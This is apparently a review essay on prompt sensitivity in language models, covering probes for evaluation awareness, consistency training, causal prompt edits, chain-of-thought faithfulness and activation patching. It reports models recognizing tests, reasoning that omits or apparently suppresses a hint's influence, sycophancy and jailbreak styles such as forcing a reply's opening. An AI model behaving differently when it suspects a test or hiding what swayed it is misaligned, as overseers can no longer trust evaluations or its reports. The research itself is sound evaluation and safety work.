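It is difficult to tell whether a model recognizes a test or only its format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined this with probes that read a model's activations. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova added ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and test items rewritten as conversation. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe labelled as tests, using activations from Llama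 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training with format varied separately |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary requests in conversational form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. It responded to layout rather than style, since rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on it.

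The second probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested. That probe was trained on examples of all four kinds, while the usual one was trained on only two. The test items and the ordinary requests also came from different datasets, so the probe might have learned to tell the datasets apart. Neither probe shows whether the model uses the information when it answers.

This affects earlier findings about model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports, according to Devbunova's summary, that awareness measured with probes follows a power law in models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Part of that trend could arise because larger models represent the format more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore also controls for benchmark features when studying awareness in open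 models.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models whether a prompt was a test and why. Another language model sorted the explanations. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details, such as invented website names, in over 90% of their explanations. Models with around 12 billion parameters did so in about 60%, and in about 35% they recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose.

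A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. Both results suggest that removing obvious formatting cues would more easily keep a very small model from recognizing a test than a somewhat larger one. They are weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger than any of these.

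### When a model should adapt

A useful check is whether the information would change the right answer if the user stated it outright. "I live in Mexico" should change the answer to a question about emergency numbers, so a clue to the user's country can reasonably change it too. But a user's belief that the answer to a sum is B shouldn't affect the model's answer, whether the user states that belief or only hints at it.

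Because clues are uncertain, a model should also weigh how likely each situation is. If u stands for the user's situation, x for the prompt and V(y, u) for the value of answer y in that situation, the best answer maximizes

Σ P(u | x) · V(y, u),

where the sum covers all possible situations. Suppose someone asks in Spanish which number to call for an ambulance, and the chances are 60% that they are in Spain and 40% that they are in Mexico. Answering only "112", the number in Spain, would be wrong for Mexico 40% of the time. Giving 112 for Spain and 911 for Mexico costs a few extra words and covers both. A model that ignored the language might give the American number and no other, which would be right in Mexico only by luck.

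The formula works less well when users have a reason to mislead the model. If the model guesses that a user is a doctor, it can safely give a more technical explanation, since a wrong guess does little harm. But if it gave dangerous instructions based on the same guess, anyone who learned medical vocabulary could get them.

The check also separates two effects of a test-like format. A model should reply with a letter when given lettered options. But it should be just as honest, and refuse harmful requests just as often, whether or not the prompt looks like a test. A developer who found a difference in honesty or refusals could try BCT, using the version of the prompt that produces better behaviour as the clean one. The training pairs would need to vary the prompt's format and purpose independently, as Devbunova did, because otherwise the model might learn to be consistent only on prompts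 that look like benchmark questions.

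## Does the cause of a response change have to be known first?

Consistency training can teach a model to ignore a misleading remark even if nobody knows how the remark influenced it. Some researchers think this gets the order wrong. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, call it arbitrary to fine-tune models on more and more examples while the mechanism behind prompt sensitivity remains poorly understood. A fuller argument for diagnosing first has four steps:

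1. The same visible change in an answer can have different causes.
2. Different causes need different remedies.
3. If developers fit a remedy to the failures they have seen, it may miss the cause and fail on new prompts.
4. Developers therefore have to find the cause before they can solve the problem.

There is good evidence for the first three steps. If a score drops when an evaluator changes "A." to "(A)", the model may have chosen more wrong options, or the scoring software may have failed to recognize correct answers. Retraining the model would be the right fix only in the first case. Training could not have repaired the faulty routine that picked Claude's tokens in 2025. After BCT taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore users' suggestions, the model was still almost as sensitive to the order of the options.

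The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. A remedy that may fail on new prompts may also work, and developers can test it. How much they lose by skipping the diagnosis depends partly on how good the available diagnoses are.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

The table lists tests that can separate some common causes.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Distinguishing test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
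| Score drops after a layout change | The scoring software can't read the answers | Have a person with the answer key mark the same outputs | Fix the scoring |
| Score drops after a layout change | The model was undecided between two options | Compare the probabilities of the top two options | Vote over several templates |
| Score drops after a layout change | The answer letter now forms a different token | Change only the tokens and keep the visible text the same | Correct the template |
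| Answer changes without any edit | The software draws tokens at random | Set the temperature to 0 | Average over several runs |
| Answer changes without any edit | Server load or a bug alters the calculation | Run the prompt on another server or an earlier software version | Fix the order of calculation, or restore the earlier version |
| Model garbles one word | The word is a glitch token | Build the word from other tokens and see if the failure stops | Replace the token in the prompt |
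| Model garbles one word | The model doesn't know the word | Build the word from other tokens and see if the failure continues | Define the word in the prompt |
| Model gives the user's wrong answer | The user's remark swayed it | Remove the remark and see if the answer changes | BCT or ACT |
| Model gives the user's wrong answer | It would have made the mistake anyway | Remove the remark and see if the answer stays the same | Train it on the subject |
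| Model answers a disguised harmful request | It doesn't detect the harm | Look for the harmfulness signal in its activations | Add similar disguises to the safety training |
| Model answers a disguised harmful request | It detects the harm but doesn't refuse | Look for a harmfulness signal without a refusal signal | Train harmful text to activate the refusal signal |
| Model answers a disguised harmful request | It refuses only in its first few words | Force the opening of a harmful reply | Train on refusals that start partway through a reply |

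Several causes can also act together, such as a narrow margin between two options and a preference for one letter.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to change it, leave the rest of the prompt alone and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure in a system called CHIVE. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.

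In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The difference is too large to be explained by random sampling, and the results with the other names show that Gemma was relying on what the names suggested.

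This finds the cause in the prompt, but it doesn't explain how the names affected Gemma's internal computation or why training made the model rely on them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore limit their explanations to behaviour.

An edit can also change more than one thing. Deleting "I think the answer is (B)" removes an opinion, a mention of the letter B and several tokens. Three replacements would help to separate their effects:

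- "I don't think the answer is (B)" reverses the opinion but keeps the letter. A model that simply repeats a letter it has just read would still favour B.
- "A random draw produced (B)" keeps the letter but gives the model no reason to trust it.
- "I had lunch at noon" adds a similar amount of text without mentioning an option.

Karvonen and colleagues used judge models to remove confounded edits from their evaluation data. They also removed cases where behaviour changed for no apparent reason, as when a small edit changed a character's name from Sarah to Anna. The remaining cases have a fairly clear cause, so we can't tell from them what share of all response changes CHIVE could explain.

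Changing one feature at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original prompt, 80% with an extra line break, 80% with the labels in lower case and 50% with both changes. Testing each change separately would miss the 30-point drop. Brittlebench found combined effects of this kind in Qwen3 8B.

Averaging over several kinds of edit can hide their effects too. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a test of social bias by only 0.12% overall. But a more formal style raised it by 1.92%, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

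### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the model what influenced it would take much less work, but models often leave out the relevant cue. Young summarizes two earlier findings in *Lie to Me* (2026). Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that misleading features of a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

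Young's own experiment tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. It added six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion, and examined the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The share of these cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average for users' opinions was 53.9%.

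A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, users who read only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For users' opinions, agreement between two of the classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

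*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the model. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B first and find a persuasive argument for it. The written argument would then be part of what caused the answer, although it wouldn't explain why the model began with B. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its answer, perhaps when it checks the answer at the end.

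*Thought Branches* (2025) tests where a hint takes effect by restarting the model's reasoning from different points and having the model finish it again. If the answers shift after one sentence, the hint probably took effect there, but if they shift gradually, it may have created a small bias that built up over many steps.

An explanation is most useful when someone can test it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Running the model on the edited text shows whether the explanation was right. Larger models succeeded much more often, but Kalyvas and colleagues still advise checking each model's explanations.

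Training can improve such predictions. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its answer would change if a particular cue, such as a hint or a user's stated role, were removed. The training labels came from the model's earlier behaviour, and an extra term in the loss penalised changes in that behaviour, though it still changed slightly. Where the earlier and current behaviour implied different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints and 63% for refusals.

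Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts. Changes that affected the answer tended to affect the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests the trained model used some of the same internal information for both.

In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on experiments about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. A model's explanation of its behaviour can therefore suggest what to test, but it shouldn't replace testing.

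### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests whether a difference inside the model affects its answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer becomes more like the first.

Before developing ACT, Irpan and colleagues recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on clean questions and copied them into runs that included a user's wrong suggestion. Copying the activations at every layer and every position in the prompt raised the share of answers that avoided the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them only at layer 20 raised it to 65%, which is 43% of the full improvement.

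The remaining 14% may be mostly ordinary mistakes. Gemma 2 2B answered 61% of the test questions correctly without suggestions. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one 13% of the time, even without seeing the user's remark. Irpan and colleagues also suggest that, because they patched only the prompt, the model may still have used the remark while writing its answer.

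The experiment shows that making the prompt's activations match can remove most of the remark's effect, which is good evidence that ACT has a suitable target. But it doesn't identify the cause more precisely. A model might follow the suggestion because it treats the user as a reliable source, tends to agree with whatever users say, or repeats the last letter it read. Replacing all the activations would block all of these effects, so the result can't distinguish between them.

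The layer 20 result doesn't mean that 43% of sycophancy is located there. Earlier layers still contained the effects of the suggestion, which could affect the answer as the model generated it. To locate the effect, researchers would have to patch smaller parts, such as a single attention head at a single position, and compare many combinations.

### Recent explanations of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu used a similar intervention to study differences in wording. They treat the model as a smooth function and approximate how much the log-probability of the right answer changes when the activations h change by Δh. This gives the approximate bound

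|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where ∇ log p measures how strongly the log-probability responds to each activation. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the activations for prompts with the same meaning moved further apart in later layers. Typos usually moved them more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same object together.

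The comparison is not quite fair because Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's activations to length 1, so two of them could be at most 2 apart. The distance in Llama 3.2 3B reached about 70, so they can't have applied the same scaling there. Some of the growth may come from activations becoming larger in later layers. A large bound also doesn't mean the answer changes much. If ∇ log p is (3, 0) and Δh is (0, 4), the bound is 12, but the predicted change is 0 because the activations moved in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

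Liu and Chu then copied one prompt's activations into the run of an equivalent prompt. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 without copying to 1.66 when they copied activations a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. They interpret this as proof that the distance between activations causes prompt sensitivity. But later layers compute their output from these activations, so making the activations more alike should make the outputs more alike, whatever made them differ. The experiment shows how the difference reaches the answer, but not why the model responds to the wording.

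Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how words work in combination. They mask different sets of words and measure how strongly the model favours the right answer. For the words "green" and "hand", the joint contribution is

I = v(both) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the right answer when only the named words are visible. If the four values are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, I is 1.2. Most of the effect then comes from the combination, as one would expect for an idiom that means "beginner".

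Qin and colleagues repeated this for 50 open models with slightly different templates. In their example cases, 60–80% of the important contributions changed sign or changed substantially in size even though the answer stayed the same. Contributions were more stable in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions and in prompts with solved examples. These factors mainly stabilized the contributions of small groups of words, while those of large groups remained unstable. Contributions were less stable in models that send each token through only some of their parameters.

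The method may show that a steady answer depends on unstable parts, but those parts don't have to correspond to steps in the model's computation, because any function's output can be split this way. Masking words also produces sentences that the model would rarely encounter. In addition, two unstable parts can cancel out without making the answer fragile.

Tools that translate activations into words have not yet made diagnosis easier. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. Opus did no better with any of three such tools, and results were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. These results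 don't count against patching, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because it would have come close to running the experiment itself.

### Predicting which wordings will fail

If researchers understood prompt sensitivity well, they should be able to predict a failure without running the model. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called PromptSET to test this. It contains 11,469 questions from the factual question collections TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with nine rewordings of each question. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo wrote the rewordings, and the dataset records which prompts the models answered correctly.

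To predict which prompts would succeed, Razavi and colleagues asked language models to judge them, trained text classifiers, and adapted methods that estimate how well a search engine will handle a query. Llama predicted success on nearly every TriviaQA prompt, and fewer than half of its predictions were right. The best method reached 66% accuracy.

The best accuracy on HotpotQA was 71%. The published scores imply that only about 11% of the prompts received a correct answer, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate, at about 89%.

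PromptSET tests whether a method can predict that a model will answer correctly, not whether it can predict that rewording will change the response. A method could do well by identifying easy questions without detecting any effect of the wording. Some rewordings also change the question slightly. One replaces "which city" with "which geographical location" in a question about where the Blue and White Niles meet, which makes the expected answer, Khartoum, less obvious.

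The CHIVE data allow a more direct test, because each item is a question about whether a particular edit changes a particular behaviour. After training on such items, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B predicted the effects of edits on their own behaviour much better, including on conversations from a new source. They did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no special training. However, the test included only edits that changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. Moderate effects would probably be harder to predict.

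### Progress without a diagnosis

Results from consistency training are the best evidence that the cause of a response change doesn't have to be known first. BCT doesn't rely on a theory of why jailbreaks work, yet it reduced them far more than ACT did in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues write that they were wrong to expect that ACT would either be too difficult to train or clearly beat BCT because it acts on the model's internal computation.

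Training on many phrasings also doesn't require knowing why a response changes. But in Sadrieh's comparison, just shuffling the phrasings gave higher average scores than methods based on ideas about conflicting gradients or internal representations.

Understanding the cause of a response change could still be useful despite these results. ACT acts on internal states, but it isn't based on a diagnosis of jailbreaks. It pulls activations together at every layer without first finding out which ones matter. Its weaker results show that a method isn't better just because it works inside the model. Shuffled training also did little to make the larger models more stable, so it doesn't solve the problem for a developer who wants the same answer to every phrasing.

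Some of the most effective remedies depend on knowing the cause. GlitchPatch repairs most glitch tokens because its designers knew that the model had hardly trained on those tokens but could read the same text when it was split into other tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to repeat the glitch tokens made no use of this knowledge and halved the model's exam score. The discovery that refusals often depend on the first few words of a reply led directly to training on refusals that start later. Knowing the cause also helps explain why a remedy fails. ACT can't stop an attack that forces the opening of a reply, because the forced words come after the prompt and leave the activations on the prompt unchanged.

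Trying a remedy can also reveal the cause of a problem, just as restoring an earlier version of software can show whether a recent change introduced a bug. If BCT reduces sycophancy but leaves the effect of option order unchanged, the two problems probably differ in some important way. Developers can often learn more by trying a simple remedy on new cases than by studying the old ones for longer.

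### What a developer needs to understand

Developers usually need only a rough diagnosis to make progress. They should know whether the scoring, the server, the tokenizer or the model caused the change, because a fix for one seldom helps with another. Repeating prompts and changing one feature at a time can often identify the cause in a few hours. A CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars. Once the model is clearly the cause, developers can reasonably try BCT or voting without waiting for a theory of its activations.

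Choosing the permitted edits requires developers to judge what the user meant, which even a complete account of the model's circuits wouldn't settle. In one CHIVE case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The experiment shows that the phrase changed the story, but not whether it should have. "Hooked" can suggest addiction, so a darker story may be a fair reading of the prompt.

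The case for understanding the cause is stronger when developers need a guarantee about prompts they haven't tested. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from normal use, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. That estimate doesn't apply to a new kind of prompt or to an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

For some edits, though, developers can guarantee an unchanged answer without knowing why the model is sensitive to them. Four answer options have 24 possible orders. If software runs all 24 and averages each option's probability, the result can't depend on the order the user chose, because the same 24 prompts always go into the average. This holds for every future question as long as the calculations are repeatable, but the answer may still be wrong. Software can also remove duplicate spaces before a prompt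 reaches the model, so they can't affect the response. That would be a mistake for Python code, where spaces affect how a program runs.

Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a question or all the disguises for a harmful request, so this approach doesn't extend to them. A guarantee would require showing that a disguise can't influence the part of the computation that determines whether the model refuses. Current interpretability work is far from that. The patching result for sycophancy comes from a model with 2 billion parameters, and it required a clean version of every prompt, which an attacker doesn't supply.
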